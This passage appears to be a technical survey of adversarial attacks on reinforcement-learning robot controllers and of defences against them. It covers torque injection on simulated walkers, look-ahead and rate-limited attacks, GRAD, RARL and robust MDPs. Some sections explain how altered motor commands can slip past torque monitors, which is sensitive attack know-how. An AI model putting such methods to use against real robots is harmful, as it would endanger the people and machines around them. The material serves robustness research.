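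The researchers tested the attacks on two simulated walkers they had trained with PPO. Ant-v2 has four legs and eight joints, and Humanoid-v2 has two legs and 17 joints. Each search method had about 21 hours of computing time on Ant and 37.5 hours on Humanoid. Differential evolution found the strongest attack on Ant and did about as well as random search on Humanoid.

None of the three methods needs access to the network, but they all need many trial walks. For Ant, one generation of 120 candidates takes 12,000 walks. An attacker would therefore need a simulator and a working copy of the policy, because nobody could run that many trials on someone else's robot unnoticed.

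Otomo and colleagues then tested budgets from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 walks at each. Ant's return fell markedly from $\varepsilon=0.3$ upwards, while Humanoid's hardly moved at any budget. The most damaging errors for Ant at $\varepsilon=0.5$ were:

| Leg | Hip | Ankle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| 2 | +0.44 | +0.35 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.45 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.47 |

This attack unbalances the gait by strengthening three legs and leaving the other almost unchanged. Across the final population of 120 candidates, the errors concentrated on leg 4, which contributes most to walking. The extra torque there pushes the body upwards, and the robot tends to fall.

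### How much the Ant result proves

Part of the difference between the two robots may come from the scoring. Leaving out a small penalty for impacts, the rewards per step for a forward speed $v$ are

$$R_{\text{Ant}}\approx v-0.5\lVert a\rVert^2+1,\qquad R_{\text{Humanoid}}\approx 3v-0.1\lVert a\rVert^2+5$$

The researchers calculated the reward from the altered torques, so an attack that raises every torque by 45% multiplies the effort penalty by $1.45^2\approx2.1$, even if the robot walks exactly as before. If $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is normally 2, Ant loses an extra 1.1 points per step, which is more than its bonus for staying upright. Humanoid loses an extra 0.22 points per step, while its bonus is 5.

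Animations of the attacked Ant show it falling, so the attack disturbs the gait. But the return alone cannot distinguish instability from wasted effort. A count of falls or the distance walked would have been more informative. Otomo and colleagues offer two other explanations for Humanoid's resistance: it fell often during training and so learned how not to fall, and it has fewer feet on the ground through which a wrong torque can act. The search may also have failed, because Humanoid has more than twice as many joints to search over than Ant and a fixed error may be the wrong kind of attack for it.

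In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice, that Ant is a simplified model, and that nobody had checked the result on a real robot. They left joint torques out of their own attack on a real four-legged robot.

The objection to the model carries a good deal of weight. Ant's policy sets torques directly, whereas the policy of a real legged robot often outputs a target angle $q^*$ for each joint. A fast inner controller, called a PD controller, then calculates the torque from the joint's actual angle $q$ and speed $\dot q$:

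$$\tau=K_P(q^*-q)-K_D\,\dot q$$

Multiplying $\tau$ by 1.3 is equivalent to raising both gains, $K_P$ and $K_D$, by 30%. The joint becomes stiffer and reaches its target sooner, so the gap $q^*-q$ shrinks and the torque falls. The inner controller, which has no counterpart in Ant, therefore removes some of the excess torque before the policy's next action. A real motor also has a maximum torque, and a motor already using more than about two-thirds of it cannot deliver 49% more.

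Rarity matters less if the method is a diagnostic tool, which is mainly how Otomo and colleagues present it. They expect such errors to come from faulty motor models, noise or physical failure, and seldom from a malicious person. But the combination they found would be an odd fault, because it raises six torques at once by 33% to 49%, while worn motors usually deliver less torque than they should. A wrong calibration could raise the torque, but six independent mistakes are unlikely to combine in the most harmful way. Searching only for weakened joints, a few at a time, would be more useful for diagnosis. The most practical result is probably that one leg matters more than the others, because an engineer can use it to decide which motors to inspect first.

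### Attacks that choose their moment

An attacker who can change the error at every step has more options. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares two attacks. In both, the attacker can alter actions as the agent sends them, knows the agent's network and has a copy of its training environment. The myopic attack looks for the most harmful change at the current step and may change each action by at most $b$. The look-ahead attack can divide a total budget $B$ unevenly over a window of $H$ steps.

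The look-ahead attack divides its budget by running copies of the agent and the environment $H$ steps ahead. It calculates a harmful change for each step and gives more of the budget to steps with larger changes. It then applies only the current step's change, subtracts the amount used from the budget and plans again. With $B=5$ and $H=5$, the myopic attack gets a budget of 1 at every step, while the look-ahead attack could use 3 at one step, 2 at another and none at the other three.

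The main test used a simulated lunar lander trained with PPO, with ten episodes per setting. With a total budget of $B=3$ over $H=5$ steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward. At $B=5$, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. Spreading the same budget over ten steps weakened both attacks. The advantage of looking ahead shrank at larger budgets, as both attacks approached the maximum possible damage. Lee and colleagues found the same general pattern on a simulated two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots.

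These budgets are sizable. A change of 1 is half the full range of the lander's engine commands, which run from −1 to 1. The attack also involves less planning than its name implies, because the copied agent takes unaltered actions in the simulated future. The attacker therefore learns when the agent will be sensitive but, unlike the best attacker of the rover, cannot work out how one change would set up the next. Replanning at every step partly compensates for this.

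Like the search on Ant, the attack showed which actuator matters most. It altered the up-and-down engine more than the sideways ones in nearly every episode. In one episode it stopped altering the sideways engines after 270 steps. The lander had touched down, but then took off again and hovered until time ran out, which wasted fuel and lowered the reward.

Lee and colleagues describe the look-ahead constraint as temporally coupled. It makes time steps share a perturbation budget but doesn't limit the change from one step to the next, so the perturbation can still reverse in a single step, at least in simulation.

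### Training for commands that go wrong

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two models of unreliable actions, mainly for use in training. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $\bar a$ the adversary's, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1.

- In the probabilistic model, the environment receives $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$ and $a$ the rest of the time.
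- In the noisy model, it always receives the mixture $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$.

Suppose the agent commands 0.8, the adversary wants −1, and $\alpha=0.1$. Under the probabilistic model, the motor delivers 0.8 on about nine steps out of ten and full reverse on the rest. Under the noisy model, it delivers 0.62 on every step. The average is 0.62 in both cases, but training under the probabilistic model prepares the agent for sudden shocks, which Tessler and colleagues compare to an abrupt push. Training under the noisy model prepares it for a lasting bias, which they compare to a robot that is heavier or lighter than expected.

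The models also differ in whether the agent gains by acting at random. For example, an agent might control a fan and earn a reward equal to the fan's speed in either direction, with $\alpha=0.5$. In the noisy model, an adversary who knows that the agent always chooses 1 can choose −1 and stop the fan. If the agent flips a coin between 1 and −1, its average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary chooses in advance. In the probabilistic model, an agent that always chooses 1 earns at least 0.5 because its command takes effect half the time. Tessler and colleagues proved that the probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while the noisy model may not.

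In the experiments, the agent and the adversary trained together using DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm. The settings were chosen on the one-legged robot Hopper, where the probabilistic model worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model was more erratic, and small changes in its settings could radically alter its results. In most MuJoCo tasks, agents trained with either model outperformed those trained with ordinary DDPG, whether random actions replaced some of the agent's own or nothing disturbed the robot. The probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, perhaps because an adversary that can topple the pole leaves the agent little chance to learn.

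Those tests used random disturbances and altered masses, so they show tolerance of accidents, not resistance to an attacker. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested several attackers. Their method, OA, trains an extra, worst-case critic much like WocaR's:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\min_{\lVert p\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\pi(s')+p\big)\Big]$$

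Because the attacker changes the action directly, the method only has to search the actions within $\varepsilon$ of the intended one, which it does with PGD. The policy then trains on a weighted mixture of this critic and an ordinary one. When the gradients from the two critics conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

The extra, worst-case critic can also be used to make a strong attack. For an ordinary PPO-trained Ant, the return depended heavily on how the perturbations were chosen. Ant earned 2,964 without interference, 2,429 under random changes within the budget, and 1,876 when every change was as large as allowed but random in sign. An attack using an ordinary critic cut the return to 540, and one using the worst-case critic cut it to −114.

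The next table shows average returns without an attack and under the worst-case critic for agents that Nie and colleagues trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG. "Action-robust" is the better of the two models from 2019.

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
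| Action-robust | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest score in every column, but its lead under the strongest attack is small except on Ant. On Walker2d and Hopper, it beats training with random action noise by less than 140 points, with standard errors of 147 to 384. It does much better than noise training against the weaker attack, which uses an ordinary critic, scoring 2,554 on Hopper compared with 1,149. A designer with limited time could therefore reasonably start with noise training, but it doesn't replace testing against a strong attacker.

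The 2019 models collapsed on Ant and HalfCheetah, although the original paper reported gains in most tasks. Nie and colleagues regard the loss of normal performance as a common problem when an agent trains alongside an attacker. Poor tuning may also explain part of the loss, because Nie and colleagues ran the older method themselves, and Tessler and colleagues had found the noisy model very sensitive to its settings.

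### A humanoid with unreliable motors

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a real machine by training an attacker against policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. In simulation, the attacker can alter the robot's readings, its actions, the gains $K_P$ and $K_D$, and the final torques. It is penalized for each step on which it interferes, so it learns to wait. It did nothing on flat ground, but a few perturbations made the robot fall as it prepared to climb stairs.

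The researchers tested three ways of training, both under domain randomisation and under the learned attacker, with the same limits on the perturbations. The figures are success rates in simulation:

| Training | Random perturbations | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Alternating with the attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation prepared the robot well for random errors but not at all for errors chosen by an attacker. The 95.7% is a worst-case score, so a new attacker might lower it. The attacker also attacks every target at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage came from attacking the motors.

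Training against an attacker that interferes selectively worked better than training against one that interferes at every step. As the attacks grew stronger, constant interference made the policy so cautious that it performed worse in normal conditions than the policy trained with domain randomisation.

The tests on the real G1 used difficult ground but no attack. In 20 attempts at each type of terrain, replacing domain randomisation with adversarial training raised the success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. This is good evidence that adversarial training helps with ordinary difficulties, including motors that respond late or inaccurately, but the tests didn't measure how the real robot would cope with deliberate interference.

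Related work prepares robots for motor failures. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), early methods considered only a few kinds of failure, and later ones vary the joint, severity and type of fault but still draw them from a list fixed in advance. The paper adds that mounting an arm on a walking robot makes the problem harder, because the arm's weight shifts the robot's balance and a failed leg joint can also limit the arm's reach. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), a separate module identifies failed motors from the robot's recent movements and activates a policy that specialises in that failure. Such a module should recognise a dead knee but may miss six joints that are each somewhat too strong, because its list contains no similar fault.

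### Spare torque, monitors and signed commands

Training can teach a policy to compensate for a weakened motor only if the motor has torque to spare. Suppose a knee must produce 12 newton metres to push off, and an attack reduces its output by 30%. The policy then has to command $12/0.7\approx17$ newton metres. A motor with a maximum of 20 can meet that command, but one with a maximum of 15 delivers at most 10.5 under the attack, which is less than the 12 needed.

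Spare torque is a disadvantage against an attack that strengthens the motors, as the worst attack on Ant did. With $\delta=0.49$, a torque command of 12 becomes almost 18, which the larger motor can deliver. A limit in the motor's own controller, set at 14 for example, would remove most of the excess. The limit has to be higher than normal walking requires, so that the robot can recover from a stumble.

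A monitor can also compare the torque that the policy requested with the torque that the joint produced. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, a single measurement is enough to detect a discrepancy of 30% but not one of 2%. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the random error to 0.5%, so at 50 measurements a second the monitor could detect the 2% discrepancy in two seconds. A fixed attack is therefore the easiest kind to detect. An attack that switches sign can average to zero, so the monitor must also check the size of individual discrepancies.

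Comparing commanded torque with measured torque only works if the commanded value comes from the policy's original output. If someone alters the command on its way to the motor, the motor's controller will measure the torque it was told to produce and report no error. Many robots also infer torque from electric current. If the conversion factor is wrong, the inferred torque will be wrong in the same way, and the monitor needs independent evidence such as a torque sensor or the movement of the leg.

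Authentication detects commands altered in transit. The policy's computer and the motor controller share a secret key, and the computer attaches a short code calculated from the key, the command and a counter. The motor controller repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match or whose counter is out of date. The robot also needs a safe response to rejected commands, such as lowering itself slowly to the ground. Otherwise, an attacker could topple it by corrupting messages. Authentication offers no protection if the attacker controls the policy's computer, and it doesn't help with a worn or badly calibrated motor, because the commands the motor receives are genuine.

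## Perturbations that can change only a little per step

A gust of wind that pushes a robot to the left is usually still pushing it left a fiftieth of a second later, and a sensor that drifts as it warms up may read high for minutes. Most of the attacks described so far don't have to persist in this way. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers whose perturbations can change only a little per step, and proposes a defence called GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense).

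### The second limit

The attacker perturbs observations, actions or both, subject to the usual budget $\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon$ and a bound on the change per step, $\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\delta$. The second bound has no effect if $\delta\ge 2\varepsilon$, because two perturbations within the budget can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

Liang and colleagues usually set $\delta=\varepsilon/5$. The reversal time is then $2\varepsilon/(\varepsilon/5)=10$ steps, and moving from no perturbation to a full one takes five. For some of the smaller robots they used $\varepsilon/10$, which doubles both times. They found that the choice changed the trained agents' final performance by no more than 5%.

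The perturbation can reverse in ten steps, which take 0.08 seconds on the simulated robot Hopper (0.008 seconds per step) and 0.5 seconds on HalfCheetah (0.05 seconds per step). Wind rarely reverses in 0.08 seconds. The limit on change per step is also a modelling choice for the targets in these tests, because falsified data have no inertia to prevent sudden changes.

### Why steady pushes do more harm

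Suppose a mass of 1 kilogram rests on a frictionless surface, and an attacker pushes it with a force of 1 newton for 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, or one second in total. If $f_k$ is the force at step $k$, in newtons, the mass ends up at

$$x=0.02^2\sum_{k=1}^{50}f_k\,\big(50-k+\tfrac12\big)\ \text{metres}$$

Early pushes count for more because the mass keeps the speed they give it. The distance depends heavily on the order of the pushes:

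| Push | Distance after one second |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 m |
| Rising from zero by 0.2 N per step, then constant | 0.46 m |
| Random direction at each step | 0.08 m (root mean square) |
| Alternating left and right | 0.01 m |

The constant push moves the mass 50 times as far as the alternating one, although the force has the same size at every step. The second row has the same proportions as $\delta=\varepsilon/5$. Building up the push gradually reduces the distance that attacker moves the mass by only 8%.

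Constant errors in observations can be just as harmful. The trap set for the rover used two false readings, first that it had drifted left, then that it was still on the road. Both readings placed the rover too far to the left, so a single constant offset could produce both. A limit on the change per step wouldn't stop this attack, and a badly calibrated position sensor could cause the same accident.

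Averaging successive readings does little against an offset that changes slowly. The mean of ten readings cancels an error that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, but leaves a constant error of $\varepsilon$ unchanged.

The free-mass example overstates the advantage of steady pushes because nothing holds the mass in place. A robot's controller resists a push much as a spring does, and the most harmful push may be one that reverses in time with the robot's swing. With a soft spring of 10 newtons per metre, the mass completes a swing about every two seconds, which gives the attacker 50 steps between reversals, and that is plenty. With a stiff spring of 1,000 newtons per metre, a full swing takes only 0.2 seconds, so the push has to reverse every five steps. An attacker who can change the force by 0.2 newtons per step would then reach only half a newton in each direction.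 The limit on change per step therefore protects against rapid shaking but not against slow pushes.

### Two growing populations

An agent that trains against one attacker at a time may learn to resist a drift to the left and then lose that skill while learning to resist a drift to the right. GRAD avoids this by keeping every policy it has trained. It adapts policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method for solving large games that Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017. The agent and the attacker play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and each side builds up a population of policies. One round works as follows:

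1. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average returns in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium for the table. This is a set of probabilities for choosing among the agents, and another for choosing among the attackers, such that neither side could do better by changing its own probabilities.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against attackers drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the agents.
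4. Train a new attacker against agents drawn in the same way, and add it to the attackers.

For example, suppose that there are two agents and two attackers, with these returns:

| | Attacker that drifts left | Attacker that drifts right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 20 |
| Agent B | 30 | 70 |

At the equilibrium, the agent's side uses A 40% of the time and B 60%, the attacker's side uses each attacker half the time, and the average return is 50. GRAD then trains a third agent, C, against an even mixture of the two attackers. If C earns 65 against each, the new equilibrium always uses C. The next attacker has to find a weakness in C, and GRAD keeps the two old attackers in case a later agent is vulnerable to them.

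The newly trained policies are called best responses, and the process ends when they gain only a small amount or nothing. The result is an approximate equilibrium. It may consist of several agents, each with a probability, so the defender may have to store more than one network.

Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed time limit and a fixed number of discrete actions. In every round before the end, at least one side must add a deterministic policy that it did not already have, and there are only finitely many of these, so the process has to stop. This argument has three gaps when applied to a walking robot:

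- The robot's torques are continuous, so the number of possible policies is infinite. Even with discrete actions, the counting argument requires a finite number of possible observations, which the proposition leaves unstated.
- The proof assumes that each new policy comes close to the true best response. Reinforcement learning with a neural network offers no such assurance.
- A finite number can be enormous. With three actions and only ten distinguishable states, there are already $3^{10}=59{,}049$ deterministic memoryless policies, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PSRO can take exponentially long in the worst case.

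The proposition therefore explains why the method is sensible, but the evidence that it works on robots has to come from experiments.

### Five simulated robots

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on the MuJoCo tasks Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained ten agents for each setting, trained attackers from scratch against each agent, and reported results for the agent with median robustness over 100 episodes.

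For false observations, GRAD was both trained and tested against a rate-limited version of PA-AD, the attack with a director and an actor. Its average return under this attack was 45% higher than the strongest competitor's. The competitors included WocaR (an earlier defence by the same lead author) and an agent that had trained in alternation with a rate-limited attacker. GRAD's advantage therefore doesn't come only from training against this kind of attack.

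GRAD's advantage may come partly from longer training. GRAD agents trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the agents trained by alternation had 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on task difficulty. The published comparison does not separate the effect of the populations from that of the extra training.

GRAD's clearest results against altered actions are on Humanoid, where its return was 17% higher than its competitors' under a per-step attack and 40% higher under a rate-limited one. The competitors were weaker here, since WocaR prepares agents for false observations and the two action-robust models from 2019 performed badly on Ant and HalfCheetah when Nie and colleagues retested them. GRAD also did better than the 2019 models when random noise replaced up to 20% of the agent's actions, although it had not trained for this.

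A mixed attacker can falsify the observation and alter the action at the same step. Liang and colleagues kept its task manageable by having it choose one direction, which two separate procedures turn into a false observation and an altered action. Under rate-limited mixed attacks, GRAD led by at least 10% on all five robots and by about 30% on several. It also led on all five under per-step mixed attacks, by more than 20% on Humanoid.

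The main results appear only as charts, but one additional test has exact figures. It ties the attacker to the average of its last ten perturbations instead of the last one alone:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, with PA-AD | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

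GRAD leads by 36% on Humanoid but only 5% on HalfCheetah, where the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Its lead averages 19% across the five robots. This is still a useful improvement, particularly because GRAD scored about as well as the other methods when there was no attack.

Training took about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for each of the three smaller robots and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. Because this took so long, the researchers did their first tuning on a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum. They left agents with camera input for later work. GRAD trains a new best response for each side in every round, and using images would make each one slower to train.

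### When the more restricted attacker does more damage

Liang and colleagues also varied the second bound and trained new attackers at each value. The attack hurt WocaR agents most at a bound of 0.02, which corresponds to a reversal time of 5 to 15 steps with the usual budgets of 0.05 to 0.15 for these robots. The attack was weaker at very small bounds, as expected, but it also weakened when the bound was relaxed beyond 0.02, even though an optimal attacker would do at least as well with a looser bound.

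Every sequence of perturbations open to a rate-limited attacker is also open to a per-step attacker with the same budget. If $J(\nu)$ is the victim's return under attacker $\nu$, then

$$\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{per-step}}J(\nu)\;\le\;\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{rate-limited}}J(\nu)$$

The inequality assumes that both attackers have equal memory, since a rate-limited attacker must store at least its last perturbation. In the GRAD experiments both kinds had recurrent networks, so apart from chance variation between episodes, the only explanation is that the per-step attackers were not the best possible. Suppose a rate-limited attacker reduces the return to 2,000, while the best per-step attacker trained so far reduces it to 2,600. The true worst case for per-step attacks is then 2,000 or lower, so reporting 2,600 overstates the agent's robustness by at least 600.

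Liang and colleagues attribute this to the second limit leaving fewer choices at each step, which makes a strong attack easier to find in training if one exists among them. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) makes a similar point about SA-RL, which can fall short of the best attack when it has to choose many numbers at each step.

Random exploration probably also plays a part. A reinforcement learning attacker starts by trying changes more or less at random. If it picks each step's push independently, the pushes mostly cancel, and the mass in the example above moves only 0.08 metres. If it raises or lowers the last push by 0.2 newtons at random, within the limit of 1 newton, successive pushes tend to be in the same direction, and the mass moves about 0.2 metres. The rate-limited attacker therefore sees larger effects early in training and has more to learn from.

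The comparison was also somewhat uneven because the rate-limited attack had an extra setting to tune. Liang and colleagues chose the second bound according to how well the attacker's training went, and the per-step attack had no equivalent setting.

Recent evidence suggests that tuning the attacker matters a great deal. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. For each defence, they listed the most damaging 5% of the combinations, about 22. The lists had little in common, so settings that expose one defence may make another look strong. Andam et al. then tested every agent against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using SA-RL and 432 using Robust Sarsa. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200 attackers.

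Even with a search of this size, the supposedly stronger attack did not always reduce the return most. On Walker2d, an agent trained in alternation with PA-AD earned 3,737 under the most damaging PA-AD attacker and 4,701 under the most damaging SA-RL attacker, but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. All three attacks have the same budget and can change freely at every step, so at least the PA-AD and SA-RL attackers were far from the best possible attack. Testing this agent with PA-AD alone would have overstated its robustness by more than 2,000 points.

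Andam and colleagues did not test GRAD or any rate-limited attacker, so their results don't directly explain the ablation with WocaR, but they do show that the gap between the best attack found and the best attack possible can be large enough to explain it. This gap could also affect GRAD's own scores. Its return stayed roughly constant as the second bound loosened, which could mean that GRAD resists both kinds of attack or that the less restricted attackers were poorly trained.

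In a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) put the sweep at 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one robot. They also found that versions of the same defence can differ greatly in strength. Adding a separate smoothness penalty raised WocaR's worst score from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. Comparisons with WocaR, including GRAD's, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly which version the researchers trained.

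A precaution that takes less computation follows from the inequality. A tester can train an attacker with a small second bound, use it as the starting point for an attacker with a larger one, and continue until the bound reaches $2\varepsilon$. If the tester always keeps the most damaging attacker found so far, loosening the bound can never make the reported attack weaker. The figure to report for per-step attacks is then the lowest return found by any permitted attacker, including rate-limited ones. The average over attackers is a poor substitute. Andam and colleagues compared five agents, and the one with the best average return still failed catastrophically under some of the 432 attackers, while the most reliable agent had a lower average.

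### Successors and missing replications

The closest successor applies the idea to agents that have to respect a safety limit as well as earn reward. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, gave each agent a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazardous zone. Their attacker tries to raise this cost and lower the reward by falsifying observations. Its second bound grows over time:

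$$\delta_t=\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert$$

Since the bound never shrinks, it can soon stop restricting the attacker. With $\varepsilon=1$, an initial bound of 0.2 and $\alpha=0.1$, an attacker that uses its full budget would reach a bound of 2 after 18 steps. After that, it could reverse the perturbation in a single step.

The TCRL defence trains a critic for the worst-case cost, much as WocaR does for the return, and adds two constraints meant to make the sequence of rewards harder for an attacker to exploit. The critic accounts for every action that a false reading within $\varepsilon$ could cause. It therefore prepares the agent for per-step attacks and does not use the limit on how much the perturbation can change per step.

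Xu and colleagues tested a ball and a car on two simulated tasks, with 50 episodes and ten random seeds for each. Before any robust training, the ball on the running task had a cost of 242 under the rate-limited attack, compared with 11 under a per-step attack designed to maximise cost. For the car on the circling task, however, the rate-limited attack produced a cost of 3 and the per-step attack 26. The next table shows the results for agents trained with TCRL, which all had a cost of zero without an attack:

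| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, rate-limited attack | Cost, rate-limited attack | Cost, per-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 669 | 709 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball, running | 1,032 | 1,155 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, circling | 161 | 177 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car, running | 760 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The agents earned more reward under the rate-limited attack than without it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the cautious strategy that TCRL teaches, which earns somewhat less reward in normal conditions but becomes an advantage under attack. It is at least as likely that the attacker was weak. A perturbation of zero satisfies both limits, so the attacker could always do nothing. Its goal was to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the cost, and it would have done better at this on all four tasks by doing nothing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how TCRL would cope with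 a well-trained rate-limited attacker. In every task, the per-step attack raised the cost about three to four times as much as the rate-limited attack did. Xu and colleagues did not compare TCRL with GRAD.

GRAD appears to have no independent replication. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists GRAD's attack among those that further degrade robust agents, but only in a review of earlier work. Tools for replicating it mostly lack the attack. Andam and colleagues' library focuses on per-step attacks, and *RoAd-RL* (2026), another benchmark library, implements three gradient attacks on single observations. RoAd-RL also includes temporal smoothing as a defence, and tests with attacks that choose each perturbation separately could make smoothing look more useful than it would be against a slow drift.

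Several teams limit change over time during training, including drift in physical parameters, to keep the worst case from becoming impossible to handle. Schott and colleagues point out that such limits do not adapt to the agent's situation, a problem that would remain even if attackers were always trained well. On their narrow bridge, an attacker with $\delta=\varepsilon/5$ needs only five steps to build up a full perturbation, and it can begin before the agent reaches the bridge. The rate limit would give the agent a little warning, but it would not reduce the largest perturbation possible on the bridge.

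## Attacks that alter the physics of the environment

A policy usually learns in a simulator with fixed masses and floor friction. If the real robot's trunk is heavier or the floor more slippery, the same torques produce a different movement, even though the sensors read correctly and, unlike in torque injection, the motors apply the torques the policy commands. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) prepares agents for such differences by training each one alongside a second agent that pushes it. Researchers still use this method, RARL, as a baseline for newer defences.

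### A second agent that pushes

Pinto and colleagues reasoned that an error in the simulated physics acts like an extra force. Suppose a trunk has a mass $\Delta m$ that the simulator leaves out. The real robot then moves as the simulated one would if something pulled its trunk down with a force of

$$F=\Delta m\,(g+a)$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared and $a$ is the trunk's upward acceleration. For one missing kilogram, the force is 9.8 newtons while the robot stands still, 12.8 while the trunk accelerates upwards at 3 metres per second squared, and zero in free fall. Extra friction similarly acts like a force on the foot against the direction of sliding. An agent that withstands any force up to a certain size should therefore cope with a range of masses and floors, and nobody has to list them in advance.

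The adversary sees the true state at every step and applies forces to fixed points on the body, such as Hopper's foot or HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the two train in turns. The maximum force sets the difficulty. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task.

When the pole leaned over a stationary cart, the adversary learned to push the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay underneath. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have corrected it by slowing down.

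For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random seeds. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy had a return of 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and on Hopper the two were about equal. RARL policies also kept more of their return when the researchers changed the torso's mass or the floor's friction. This is slightly surprising for Hopper, since no force on the foot is equivalent to a heavier torso. Training against pushes may have given the policy a generally steadier gait.

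Later work found that RARL often fails to converge. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence of instability even in simple linear tasks. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, show how this can happen. Suppose the agent picks $x$ to maximise a function that the adversary picks $y$ to minimise:

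$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+3xy$$

At $x=y=0$, neither side can gain by moving. But the agent's best $x$ is $1.5y$, and the adversary's best $y$ is $-1.5x$. Starting from $y=1$, the agent moves to $x=1.5$, the adversary to $y=-2.25$ and the agent to $x\approx-3.4$, so each move takes them further from the solution. Stopping each turn early reduces the problem but does not remove it.

RARL's adversary can change the force it applies at every time step. Nobody could reverse a physical push fifty times a second, so the method is better suited to training than to attacking a robot in use.

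### A worst case for every state and action

The theory behind this kind of training is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces the single transition function with a set of possible ones. The agent maximises its return under the worst member of the set. The standard method, robust value iteration, repeats the update

$$v_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\,\in\,P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v_n(s')\big]$$

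where $P(s,a)$ holds the transitions that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. The inner minimum is manageable because the choice for one state and action places no restriction on any other. This independence is the rectangularity assumption: the whole set is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the drawback with a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Rectangularity lets both change completely from one step to the next. Suppose the rod can be 0.8 to 1.2 metres long and there is no friction. An attacker could set the length to 0.8 whenever the pendulum swings towards the bottom and to 1.2 when it swings away. For small swings, each pass through the bottom then multiplies the angle by $\sqrt{1.2/0.8}\approx1.22$, if the angular speed stays the same when the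 length changes. A swing of 5 degrees grows to about 17 degrees in three full swings, whereas with any fixed length it would stay at 5. A controller trained for this worst case has to expect a pendulum that gains energy without any physical source, and it may learn never to let the pendulum swing.

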